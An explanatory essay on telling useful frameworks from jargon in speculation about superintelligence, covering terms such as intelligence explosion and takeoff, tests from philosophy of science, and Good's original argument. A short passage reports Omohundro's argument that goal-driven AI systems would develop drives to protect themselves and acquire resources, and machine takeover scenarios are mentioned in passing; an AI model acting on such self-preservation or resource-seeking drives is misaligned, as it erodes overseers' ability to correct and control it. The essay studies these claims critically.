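# How to tell useful frameworks from jargon in speculation about superintelligence

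## Superintelligence, takeoff and the charge of jargon

Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it in his 2014 book of that name, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The idea is older. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Since then, the philosophers, economists and engineers who speculate about superintelligence have developed their own vocabulary. Admirers treat it as the beginnings of a theory. Critics call much of it jargon, meaning specialist words that add no claim or conceal which claim somebody is making. Both camps can be right about different words, so each term has to be judged separately.

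### The basic vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. An AGI could keep a drug company's accounts and plan its chemistry experiments about as well as the people who now do those jobs. A superintelligence would do both far better than they can.

Writers differ on whom a superintelligence must outperform. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) uses the best human brains as the standard. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, require a system more capable than large organisations of people. A machine that outperformed every individual chemist, but not a drug company's whole research division, would be a superintelligence by the first standard but not the second.

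Recursive self-improvement is AI contributing to the building of its own successors, whether or not the gains accelerate. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which each AI designs a better one and capability grows ever faster. Suppose a laboratory needs twelve months to build each new model, and each model is a fixed step better than the last. If the laboratory uses its current model to help build the next, and every model from then on takes eleven months, that is recursive self-improvement but not an intelligence explosion. Now suppose that each model cuts the time needed for the next by a third. The gaps between models are twelve months, eight, five and a third, and so on. If the pattern never broke, the laboratory would build infinitely many models in 12/(1 − 2/3) = 36 months. No real laboratory could do that, partly because chips take time to make, but even a few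 rounds would be startling.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It might last decades if the gaps hold steady at eleven months, or a year or two if they shrink. Forecasters disagree about how long takeoff will last and how smooth it will be.

*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* criticizes the literature for often treating AGI, superintelligence and "ultraintelligence" (Good's older word) as interchangeable. Its own definition of ultraintelligence includes a machine's capacity to improve its own architecture. That builds part of the intelligence explosion into the definition, when it is an open question whether a very capable machine could redesign itself.

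### What a technical term can do

A framework is a set of concepts and assumptions that people reason with and derive particular claims from. Like a contract, it needs technical terms so that people don't have to write out the full definition every time.

The term "effective compute" is useful because it abbreviates a claim that somebody has already stated. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three trends of the past decade. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, investment in computing hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold, which means that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year. Multiplying the three gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold annual growth in effective compute. A reader can break the term back down into these factors, and dispute the estimate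 for algorithms while accepting the one for investment.

Terms do harm in two ways. Some sound like claims but aren't, which writers can fix by stating a claim or dropping the term. Others cover several claims that people then confuse, and writers can fix this by separating them.

The classic complaint about empty terms is *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), by the AI researcher Drew McDermott. He objected to naming parts of a program after the abilities the programmer hoped they would have, and called such names "wishful mnemonics" (a mnemonic here is a name that helps a programmer remember what a piece of code is for). For example, a researcher might call the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND and from then on talk about a program that understands. In a passage that Melanie Mitchell quotes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), McDermott warns that this researcher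 "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". He suggests that the researcher call the loop G0034 instead, and then see whether he can convince himself or anyone else that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

The check works because the computer runs the same instructions under either name, so whatever still persuades people after the renaming must come from what the program does. McDermott's example was the General Problem Solver of the late 1950s, whose name he blamed for "a lot of needless excitement and distraction". He would have called it LFGNS, for "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher", according to C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* page.

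Renaming a program does not show that it lacks understanding, though. G0034 may turn out to implement some part of understanding, and McDermott held that the researcher was begging the question only "until proven innocent", a qualification that sceptics sometimes forget. Mitchell extends the complaint to the names of tests, such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation. When a program beat the human score on tests of this kind, headlines announced that machines had outperformed people at understanding language, though the tests covered only a narrow version of the skill. In 2021 she also judged that AI systems were still far from the general abilities in the tests' names. That judgement has held up poorly, but her complaint about the names still stands, because inferring the ability from the label was a mistake in 2021 whatever machines did later.

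The habit persists with current language models, which write out intermediate text before they answer. Many researchers call this text the model's "thoughts". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kambhampati and colleagues call that label "wishful" too, and say that it creates false confidence in what the models can do.

McDermott's exercise is easy to apply to terms about superintelligence. If we rename the intelligence explosion "process 7", we still have the claim that each generation of AI speeds up the building of the next, which somebody could in principle measure. Much less remains if we rename takeoff "period 7", because the word suggests an aircraft that leaves the ground at one moment and then climbs steeply, and the definition doesn't include a distinct starting moment or a steep rise. A person who predicts "a takeoff" without giving its length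 or shape has predicted little beyond the eventual arrival of superintelligence.

### One word, several claims

Overloaded terms are harder to catch, because each claim made with the word may be clear on its own. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) describe how AI research generally uses terms that have both a narrow technical sense and a broad everyday one. The everyday sense attracts attention and money, and when a critic objects, the speaker can retreat to the technical sense. One of their examples is a paper by Wei and colleagues on "chain-of-thought" prompting, a method that gets a language model to produce intermediate steps before its answer. Wei and colleagues leave open in the text whether the network is actually reasoning, but they state in the title that the method "elicits reasoning".

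LaCroix and colleagues call this practice "glosslighting", a term open to their own objection. It echoes "gaslighting", which suggests deliberate deceit, yet they state that their account does not require intent to deceive. A reader may take the term as an accusation of deliberate deceit, although the definition supports only the milder claim about foreseeable effects.

"Recursive self-improvement" also has two senses. The broad sense covers AI that creates or selects better training data for the next generation of AI, and Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that this is already happening. The narrow sense is a loop in which each gain makes the next one come faster. Evidence for the broad claim is easy to find and does not establish the narrow one, but many listeners who hear that "recursive self-improvement has begun" will believe both. The use of "singularity" has moved even further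 from its original meaning. In mathematics it is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite, as the number of models did at month 36 in the laboratory example. Genewein and colleagues note that people now commonly use the word for the outcome of any rapid takeoff, including growth with no such point.

Confusion about what "AGI" means shows up in forecasts of when it will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two milestones sound similar, but the dates are 69 years apart, partly because full automation requires businesses to deploy the machines. Changing how a question was framed, with the definition held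 fixed, could also move an answer by ten to fifteen years.

The disagreement is only partly about words. The RAND paper finds that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, reach very different conclusions even when they share a definition. Clearer terms would remove some of the disagreement and make the rest easier to see.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the same system can count as AGI or not, depending on how one turns the definition into a test, and treats this as a more serious problem than the concept being immature. It draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of "essentially contested concepts", words from politics, art and morality that mix description with praise or blame, so that no amount of evidence ends the argument over their use. If AGI is a word of that kind, better measurement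 will never settle whether a given system qualifies, but it could still settle whether the system can do a particular job, such as a chemist's, which is often what the person asking wanted to know.

These ambiguities already matter in practice, because legislators use such words in bills and AI companies use them in the thresholds that trigger their safety measures. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) records that the Statement on Superintelligence of late 2025 called for a "prohibition", whereas an earlier appeal by the same organisation had called for a "pause". Nobody can enforce a prohibition without knowing what it covers.

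### Why speculation is not itself a fault

McDermott's criticism leaves room for thinking about machines that do not exist. In the abstract of his essay, he places AI on the border of "crackpottery" but defends the field's taste for strange ideas, because nobody in it can get anywhere without following them up. He also admitted to the mistakes he ridiculed, as the programmer Jocelyn Paine (2009) points out in a post also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. In another of those mistakes, a researcher identifies the shortcomings of version I of a program and then behaves as if that were the same as having written version II, which discourages others from doing the work. It is easy to make the same mistake when discussing future AI, since describing a system in detail can come to feel like knowing that it will work.

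What attitude should one take to speculation, then? The philosopher Peter Achinstein, in a 2019 book on the question, distinguishes three answers, which Samuel Schindler's review, *Speculation*, sets out:

- The conservative answer is that scientists should not speculate at all. Its motto is Isaac Newton's *hypotheses non fingo*, "I feign no hypotheses".
- The moderate answer permits speculation on condition that the speculator submits it to empirical tests. Achinstein associates it with William Whewell and Karl Popper.
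- The liberal answer, which he associates with Paul Feyerabend, permits speculation without any constraint.

Achinstein rejects all of them. Newton himself did not follow the conservative rule. The moderate rule does not specify when the tests must happen, which is a problem for claims about superintelligence, because the decisive observation may be decades away or come too late to be useful. Unlimited licence provides no way to tell good speculation from bad, though Adrian Currie (2021), in *Science & Speculation*, thinks this reading of Feyerabend reflects his slogans more than his views. Achinstein prefers what he calls a pragmatic view, in which the standards depend on the aims and knowledge of the people involved. Schindler finds him "disappointingly unclear" about what those standards are, and the criticism seems fair.

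Achinstein counts a hypothesis as a speculation for a person if that person introduces it to explain, predict or the like without knowing that there is evidence for it. Whether someone is speculating therefore depends on what counts as evidence. On the usual Bayesian conception, a fact *e* is evidence for a hypothesis *h* if it raises the probability of *h* (P(*h*|*e*) > P(*h*)). Achinstein has a stricter requirement, that the probability of an explanatory connection between *h* and *e*, given *e*, exceed one half. Suppose that rising test scores raise somebody's probability of superintelligence within twenty years from 10% to 15%. This person has evidence on the Bayesian conception, and so is no longer speculating, but is still speculating on Achinstein's. A critic who says "that's just speculation" could therefore be making either of two claims, and ought to say which.

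The definition also covers assumptions that nobody believes. Achinstein's example is the incompressible fluid that James Clerk Maxwell imagined in 1855 to help with the mathematics of electric and magnetic fields. Chris Haufe objects in his review of *Speculation* that such a fluid no more lacks evidence than Hamlet's noble birth does, since Maxwell never asked anyone to believe in it. Haufe seems right, and his point applies to stories about future AI. Their writers sometimes offer them as illustrations and sometimes as forecasts, and only the forecasts can be criticized for lacking evidence.

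Currie goes further and removes evidence from the definition of speculation. He observes that nearly every scientific result reaches beyond the data, so a definition based on missing evidence makes nearly all of science speculative to some degree and gives no guidance on what to do about it. He instead calls a hypothesis speculative when its purpose is to be productive: to open up new research, to serve as scaffolding for a theory or an experiment, to show that something is possible, or to link separate bodies of knowledge. In his example, an animal lineage disappears from the fossil record at about the time when grassland replaces forest. The guess that the change of habitat killed off the animals connects what palaeontologists know about the lineage with what ecologists know about grasses, and it suggests what to look for next. A hypothesis can serve these purposes and also be a candidate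 for belief.

How much evidence a hypothesis needs depends on its purpose. If it is meant only to show that something is possible, weak support is enough, although it must fit with what people already know. The strength of the support matters when the hypothesis is meant to link two bodies of knowledge. An argument that an intelligence explosion *could* happen may therefore serve its purpose without giving anyone much reason to expect one. Anyone who uses the same argument to predict when the explosion will happen, or to justify a law, needs much stronger evidence.

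This lets Currie sort three common complaints about speculation from the scientific literature: that it falls short of scientific standards, that it is dangerous in public, and that it only reinforces what people already believe. He thinks it is a mistake to reject a hypothesis merely because it is speculative, but fair to object when someone presents a provisional hypothesis as an established finding. The public danger arises in much the same way, when outsiders mistake a guess for a finding. He illustrates the third complaint with a museum display of *Tyrannosaurus rex* fighting *Triceratops*. There is no evidence for this scene, but people have pictured it for generations because they enjoy watching duels. A machine takeover scenario that follows the plot of a familiar film deserves the same suspicion, and so does a scenario of smooth, manageable progress that suits the person telling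 it.

The weakness in Currie's account is that productivity could excuse almost any speculation, since almost any idea has led somebody to write another paper. He had a stricter test in earlier work with Kim Sterelny, where speculation counts as idle unless it directs further inquiry, for instance by setting up alternative scenarios and guiding a search for evidence that would favour one over the other. In the later account, he asks for more detail about each speculation's purpose and the situation of the people making it, but he doesn't set rules. He regrets that scientists have far fewer explicit standards for speculation than for the results they assert, though he suspects that many already apply such standards without spelling them out.

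## Five tests for a speculative framework

Currie is right that scientists have few explicit standards for speculation, but philosophers and psychologists have developed standards for other purposes that also apply here. Five of them suit talk about superintelligence: restatement, measurement, risky prediction, revision and use. A framework need not pass them all, since an idea may guide good work even if it is too new to have faced a risky prediction. Passing one test doesn't guarantee that a framework is useful either, because a quantity that anyone can measure may have no bearing on the future.

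### Restatement

The simplest test is to ban the word. In *Taboo Your Words* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, borrows a rule from a party game in which players get a partner to guess a word without saying it. People in an argument have to give up the disputed term and its synonyms, and describe what they would observe or how the thing works inside. Suppose one person says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and another says it doesn't. Without the word "sound", the first is talking about vibrations in the air and the second about somebody's experience of hearing, so they have nothing left to argue about. A ban can also expose a disagreement, as when two people both call Socrates "human" but only one expects him to die after drinking hemlock.

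Yudkowsky guessed that at least half of a group of futurists would say artificial intelligence was coming within thirty years. He thought their agreement might not last if they had to describe what they expected to see without words like "computers" or "think". His exercise allows no label at all, so it is harder than McDermott's renaming of programs, which still leaves a label such as G0034.

The restated claim must also imply something about what will happen. In *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines an English professor who teaches that a certain novelist is "retropositional", as shown by the "alienated resublimation" in his books. The professor can add only that alienated resublimation is typical of retropositional authors. A student could learn this for an exam and still not know what to expect from the novels. Yudkowsky recommends asking what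 a belief leads you to expect and, better still, what it rules out.

A belief can pass even if it is about something nobody can see. A person who drops a bowling ball from a 120-metre building can't see gravitational acceleration, but can use its value, 9.8 metres per second squared, to predict a crash about five seconds later. Nobody has seen a superintelligence either, but claims about one could pass in the same way if they help us predict something we can observe.

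The test's main weakness is that it rewards fluency. People often have a good concept before they have good words for it, so a restatement may fail even when the concept is sound. For example, somebody might restate "surprising" as "improbable", but any particular car number plate is improbable, and we see them all day without surprise. "Surprising" plainly refers to something, so the right response is to look for a better restatement. It is reasonable to give up on a term only after its users have tried several times to restate it.

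### Measurement

The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that a concept means nothing more than the operations people use to measure it. Length, for example, is what you get by laying rods end to end. He accepted the awkward consequence that a distance calculated from angles of light is, strictly, a different concept from a length measured with rods. If he were right, no test could mismeasure intelligence, because each test would define its own concept of intelligence.

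In 1955, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl offered a looser standard, which they called construct validity, for attributes such as anxiety that no single procedure defines. Psychologists have a theory of how anxiety relates to other things, such as a racing pulse or avoiding exams, and they can check whether questionnaire scores relate to those things as the theory implies. If they don't, the questionnaire or the theory is flawed.

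Two things to check in a speculative framework are whether different people who follow its procedure get the same answer, and whether its conclusion survives a reasonable change of measure. Suppose that three successive AI models complete 60%, 80% and 90% of a set of tasks. The gain shrinks from 20 percentage points to 10, so progress seems to be slowing. But the failure rate halves each time, from 40% to 20% to 10%, so progress seems to be steady. Both calculations are correct, so a claim of a slowdown based on these figures mostly reflects the choice of scale. For some growth models of an intelligence explosion, there is a proof that the conclusion depends on the measure.

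The problem also arises with real data. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a science of AI should study how models develop during training. They cite Kangaslahti and colleagues, who found that a model's overall error falls smoothly during training, but that its error on particular kinds of example can fall in sudden steps. Someone asking whether AI abilities arrive gradually or abruptly could get either answer from the same training run. *Position* also warns that findings can change with the random numbers used to start training, so repeating a measurement on the same finished model does little to show that a finding would hold if the model were trained again.

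A procedure can pass this test and still reliably measure the wrong thing. This danger is greater with machines than with people. Long experience has shown that people who pass a law exam can usually do other legal work. We cannot assume the same of machines, so an exam that is valid for law students may not be valid for software.

### Risky prediction

Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. A good theory makes risky predictions that turn out to be right. In 1978 Meehl illustrated this with an imaginary theory of the weather. If he predicted that it would rain at some time in April, nobody would be impressed when it did. If he predicted rain on seven days of the month and it rained on exactly seven, people might think he was lucky. If he named the seven days and got them all right, they would start to get interested in the theory.

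Biderman and colleagues use a famous example from biology. In 1862 Charles Darwin came across an orchid from Madagascar that keeps its nectar at the end of a spur nearly 30 centimetres long. Something had to pollinate it, so he predicted that the island had a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later.

How far should a success like this change anyone's mind? That depends on how likely the result was on the rival view. Let A and B be two rival views, and *e* the result. Bayes' theorem gives

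P(A|*e*) / P(B|*e*) = [P(*e*|A) / P(*e*|B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The last fraction is the odds of A against B before the result, and the fraction on the left is the odds afterwards. The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result on view A divided by its probability on view B. Suppose people who hold A gave the result a probability of 80%, and people who hold B gave it 20%. If the result happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 3 on A (a probability of 25%, if A and B are the only candidates) should move to 4 to 3, or about 57%. If it doesn't happen, the ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 1/4, and the odds fall to 1 to 12, which is less than 8%.

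If both sides had given the result an 80% chance, the ratio would have been 1 and nobody would have had a reason to change their mind. Similarly, another year of better chatbots is weak evidence for the theory of an intelligence explosion, because most sceptics expected better chatbots too.

Two results that each have a ratio of 4 multiply the odds by 16 only if they are independent on each view, and two tests of the same skill may in effect count the same result twice. Both sides also have to write down their probabilities in advance, because after the event each tends to remember having expected it and to remember the other side as having ruled it out.

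Nobody can refute the claim that superintelligence will arrive some day, because however long we wait, it could still arrive later. Suppose Ann is certain that it will arrive within the next 20 years, Bob is certain that it will arrive within the next 1,000, and each considers every year in their range equally likely. After ten years without superintelligence, the likelihood ratio for Ann's view against "never" is 0.5, so her odds have halved. Bob's ratio is 0.99, so his odds have barely fallen. Someone who says only "some day" has given no probabilities from which to calculate a ratio.

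A prediction that superintelligence will arrive can be made falsifiable by adding a date or an intermediate sign. "Once AI does half of a laboratory's research, each new model will take less time to build than the last" contains no date, but it could turn out to be false long before anyone builds a superintelligence. The sceptic's claim that superintelligence will never arrive would be refuted by a single such machine, but no number of years without one can prove it.

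The weakness of the third test is that a prediction rarely follows from a theory alone. The prediction also depends on assumptions about the circumstances, so when it fails, those assumptions may be wrong instead of the theory.

### Revision

To predict where a planet will appear in the night sky, an astronomer needs Newton's laws and the positions, masses and speeds of the planets. If the planet then turns up in the wrong place, logic shows only that at least one of the premises behind the prediction is false. Popper thought it was unscientific to save a refuted theory with an assumption made up for the purpose. Imre Lakatos, his colleague at the London School of Economics, pointed out that good scientists rescue theories all the time, often rightly.

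Lakatos therefore judged whole series of theories, which he called research programmes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains, the theories in a programme share a hard core of central claims that its supporters refuse to give up. When predictions fail, supporters instead adjust a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions around the core. A programme also includes hints about how to adjust these assumptions. In Newton's programme, an astronomer who finds a planet off course should look for another body that is pulling on it.

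Adding an assumption to explain a failed prediction can go well or badly. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus was straying from its calculated path. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws, assumed that an unknown planet was disturbing Uranus, and calculated where it had to be. In September 1846 Johann Galle looked for it in Berlin and found Neptune within a degree of the predicted position. Mercury's orbit did not fit the predictions either, because its closest point to the Sun was shifting slightly faster than Newton's laws allowed. In 1859 Le Verrier again proposed an unseen cause, this time one or more bodies inside Mercury's orbit. Some astronomers reported seeing the supposed planet, which was named Vulcan, but none of the sightings held up. In 1915 Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit without any extra planet.

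Le Verrier's method was the same, and equally respectable, both times. In Lakatos's terms, a revision is theoretically progressive if it predicts something new. Both of Le Verrier's revisions did, because each predicted where astronomers would find a new planet. A revision is empirically progressive if some of its new predictions come true, and only the Neptune revision met that test. A programme is progressive if it makes both kinds of progress. It degenerates if its revisions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing. An astronomer who explained each failed search by supposing that Vulcan was smaller and fainter would have been making the programme degenerate. Even so, Lakatos thought astronomers were right not to abandon Newton's theory over Mercury, although it turned out to be wrong.

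The case of Mercury also made Lakatos reconsider what counts as a new fact. Astronomers had known about the oddity in its orbit for decades when Einstein explained it, so under the original definition it earned Einstein's programme no credit, which seemed absurd. Lakatos's co-author Elie Zahar suggested that a known fact should count if no rival programme predicts it and the hard core was not designed to explain it, and Lakatos agreed. The amendment matters for superintelligence because the people who built the theories already knew much of the evidence, such as the growth of computing power, and a theory designed to fit that growth gets no credit for fitting it.

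Lakatos's favourite example of degeneration was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would take place in the most industrialised society. When it took place in Russia instead, they explained the failure with assumptions that Lakatos complained were "all cooked up after the event".

The same thing can happen to forecasts about AI. Suppose a forecaster predicts superintelligence by 2030 and, when it doesn't arrive, changes the date to 2035. If nothing else changes, the revision is degenerating. If the forecaster blames a shortage of chips and predicts that progress will return to its old trend within a year of the shortage ending, the revision is theoretically progressive, because that prediction could fail. Sceptics face the same requirement. Suppose a sceptic says that no machine will write a publishable proof without understanding mathematics. If a machine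 writes one and the sceptic replies that such proofs never required understanding, the sceptic must also name a new task that machines will fail.

Lakatos set no limit on how long supporters of a degenerating programme may wait for it to recover. His friend and opponent Paul Feyerabend asked, "why not wait a bit longer?" (quoted in Branahl, *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, 2024). Feyerabend argued that if scientists must abandon degenerating programmes, they will abandon some that would have recovered, but if they needn't, Lakatos's verdicts have no consequences and his method is hard to tell apart from the slogan "anything goes".

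A research programme can be abandoned too early. In the 1970s Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active encouragement, argued that the programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with the one explaining them by heredity. Thirteen years later, James Flynn documented large rises in scores from one generation to the next. The high scorers were the children and grandchildren of the low scorers, so heredity could not explain the difference, and the environmental programme became the stronger of the two.

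Lakatos replied that a philosopher's task is to appraise programmes, and that advising scientists or their funders on how to respond is a separate matter. He allowed people to stay with a degenerating programme as long as they openly admitted its failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest them. Feyerabend sent Lakatos several drafts of the argument over six years, and Lakatos's surviving letters contain many cheerful threats to demolish it but no worked-out answer. The encyclopedia treats the problem as still open.

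Feyerabend's dilemma is serious for researchers deciding where to spend their careers, but less so for people who only want to know how far to rely on a programme now. A legislator considering a law on superintelligence can take a programme's poor record into account without stopping anyone from working on it, and can change the assessment if the record improves.

Branahl tries to escape the dilemma with a third category, the stagnant programme, which is neither progressing nor degenerating. It has to meet four conditions:

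- It has gone without confirmed predictions for so long that its own researchers see a crisis.
- No rival programme is doing better.
- The obstacle lies outside the programme, for instance in the limits of instruments, budgets or human brains. A false theory or a misconceived problem does not qualify.
- The subject is too important to drop.

His main examples come from fundamental physics. Today's colliders reach roughly 10⁴ gigaelectronvolts, and a larger one might reach 10⁵ in about forty years, but some theories concern particles at around 10¹⁵. The right theory may already exist, but physicists would have no direct way to find out.

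The category describes physics well, but it would be easy to abuse. People who speculate about superintelligence can always say that the obstacle is external, since the machine does not exist yet. Branahl's third condition is meant to stop this excuse. Johannes Kepler's attempt to derive the distances of the planets from nested geometrical solids, for example, was stuck because the problem was misconceived. Those distances are an accident of how the solar system formed, so there was nothing to derive. But the dispute is often about whether a problem is misconceived. Branahl also measures importance partly by funding and the number of active researchers, and a fashionable mistake can attract both. He leaves each discipline to decide how long is too long, so Feyerabend could ask his question again. The excuse of an external obstacle has become weaker for claims about AI that speeds up AI research,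 because researchers now have systems on which to test those claims.

### Use

A framework can be useful before it has predicted anything. Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, listed fruitfulness among the marks of a good theory in *The Essential Tension* (1977). A fruitful theory reveals new phenomena, or new relations between familiar ones, and so leads to research beyond the problem it was built for. Currie means something similar by productive speculation. The test becomes stricter if we ask what work would not exist without the framework.

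Scaling laws, the formulas that relate a language model's final error to its size and the computation used to train it, do well on this test. Laboratories use them to plan training runs and to notice early that a run is going wrong, according to Biderman and colleagues, who want to extend the method to other properties, such as social bias and the memorising of private data. They distinguish three abilities, each harder than the last: predicting how training will turn out, intervening when it goes badly, and designing it in advance to produce the properties developers want.

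But usefulness is weak evidence of truth. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher could predict a property by fitting a curve to past training runs without understanding what causes it. A framework can also keep people busy with problems it created. Lakatos accused the philosopher Rudolf Carnap of this. Carnap had set out to show how facts can partly confirm scientific theories, and each attempt raised sub-problems, which raised more. He and his followers solved many of them, so the work looked healthy. But Lakatos thought it ended in technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Carnap's programme made no predictions about the world, so Lakatos could not criticise it for failed ones. He asked instead whether the problems it solved were more interesting than the one it had started with. The same question is worth asking about the more philosophical writing on superintelligence.

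### Unprecedented events and premature measures

Claims about an unprecedented event can be tested with a likelihood ratio if each side commits to probabilities for something observable. Some people object that superintelligence will arrive once or not at all, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. But a likelihood ratio doesn't require a series of cases. Astronomers discovered Neptune only once, and the discovery was strong evidence that Le Verrier was right, because the planet was so unlikely to be near the spot he predicted if he was wrong. Some steps in an argument for an intelligence explosion concern things that already exist, such as the amount of research that AI systems can do or the rate at which new ideas become harder to find.

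The objection is right about the last step, though. Even if every prediction about AI up to the human level came true, progress might not then speed up, because something that mattered little before could begin to hold it back. Correct early predictions raise the probability of the whole argument only to the extent that they would have been likely to fail if the rival views were true.

Another objection is that measuring too early narrows a concept. Once a field has a convenient test for intelligence, people start to treat the test as intelligence itself and stop noticing what it leaves out. Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* supports this worry. It reconstructs a long debate over the claim that for any polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed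 out of its middle has twice as many of each, which gives 4. Mathematicians had never needed to decide whether such a solid was a polyhedron. They could have excluded all solids with holes, but that would have thrown out some for which the formula works. The definitions improved because people kept proposing proofs and looking for counterexamples, and a fixed definition at the start would have cut this process short.

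Those mathematicians were counting corners, however. They discovered that their concept was vague because they had made a definite claim that a single odd solid could disprove. A rough measure of "intelligence" can expose vagueness in the same way, if people are willing to replace the measure when a machine scores highly but is obviously missing something. Biderman and colleagues take this attitude to their three abilities, which they treat as signs of progress towards a theory rather than as the goal. It is worth being patient with a vague concept while people are working on it, but it can't yet support a confident forecast.

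### A scheme for AI predictions

Before applying these tests to a prediction about AI, it helps to know what type of prediction it is. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) counts every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction and sorts predictions into four types. The examples in the table come from that paper.

| Type | Example | What would count against it |
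|---|---|---|
| Timelines and outcomes | An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000 | The date passes and no AI has done so |
| Scenarios | If human-level AI is cheap to run and easy to copy, it will cause mass unemployment | Such AI exists and most people keep their jobs |
| Plans | People can build AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan | Somebody carries out the plan and it doesn't work |
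| Issues and statements about the whole field | Nobody can build AI without a new understanding of knowledge | Somebody builds it without one |

They also distinguish six ways of making predictions. A causal model starts from the forces at work, as in physics. A non-causal model extends a trend without explaining it; Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, is their successful example. Taking the "outside view" means predicting that a case will turn out like others of its kind. The remaining methods are philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement. Most predictions combine several of these.

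They advise starting to judge a prediction by extracting a version that could be false. Their example is Bruce Edmonds, who used a mathematical result to argue that no intelligence can outperform all others in every possible circumstance. His claim still allows for a machine that outperforms every human in every situation humans will ever meet, so it excludes almost nothing that anyone expected of superintelligence.

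The next test is to look for hidden assumptions. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with almost any goal would develop drives to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. Armstrong and colleagues consider it nearly certain that an AI *could* develop such drives, but say that further assumptions are needed to conclude that it very probably *would*. Humans, for example, are intelligent and have goals, yet many turn down power and make little effort to become more rational.

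Trends are harder to examine because they come without stated assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest asking whether a trend would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. They apply this test to a forecast that the economist Robin Hanson extrapolated from the dates of past upheavals, such as the rise of farming and of industry. With less coal in Europe, the industrial revolution might have come much later, so the pattern in the dates could be an accident. It is harder to think of a small change that would have stopped Moore's law.

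When evidence is lacking, people rely on experts. Research suggests that experts do well when their tasks are repetitive, when they can break a problem into parts, and above all when they quickly find out whether they were right. People who forecast the arrival of AI have almost none of these advantages, and their record reflects this. Armstrong and colleagues analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI from 1950 to 2012. Excluding dates after 2100, the experts' predictions had a standard deviation of 26 years and the non-experts' 27. More than a third of all the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made, and the predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern.

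Timelines are hard to predict partly because some goals need only hard work and money, whereas others need a new idea, and nobody knows how to predict when a new idea will come. As an example of the second kind, Armstrong and colleagues asked how one would predict when somebody would solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 that was still unproved when they wrote.

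Armstrong and colleagues tried out the scheme on five well-known cases, among them Ray Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009. The most instructive comparison is between the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, and an attack on the field that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published in 1965. The Dartmouth organisers included some of the world's leading experts on computing. They broke the problem into sensible parts and thought that ten people could make a significant advance on at least one of them in a summer. Dreyfus was an outsider who compared AI research to alchemy. He predicted that the early successes would give way to unexpected difficulties, especially with ambiguous language. He was right about this, and the organisers were badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues concede that every reasonable test of quality available at the time would have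 favoured the organisers. Trusting Dreyfus on everything would also have been a mistake, because he suggested that digital computers might be near the limit of what they could do.

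## Good's intelligence explosion and Chalmers's version of the argument

The argument for an intelligence explosion began as a few sentences in a paper that is mostly about the brain. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Written out in full, his argument has five steps:

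1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Each new machine could design a successor that improves on it by at least as much as it improved on its own designer.
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

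Good wrote down every step except the fourth, which is the most doubtful. He went straight from a machine that could design better machines to the claim that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion. The first two steps are a definition and a truism, and the third follows from them. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine, it could presumably improve on its own design, since it would be a better designer than they were. But that gives only one improvement. If each later improvement were half as large as the one before, progress would soon stall. Humans would still be far behind, but only because Good's definition puts the first machine far ahead of them.

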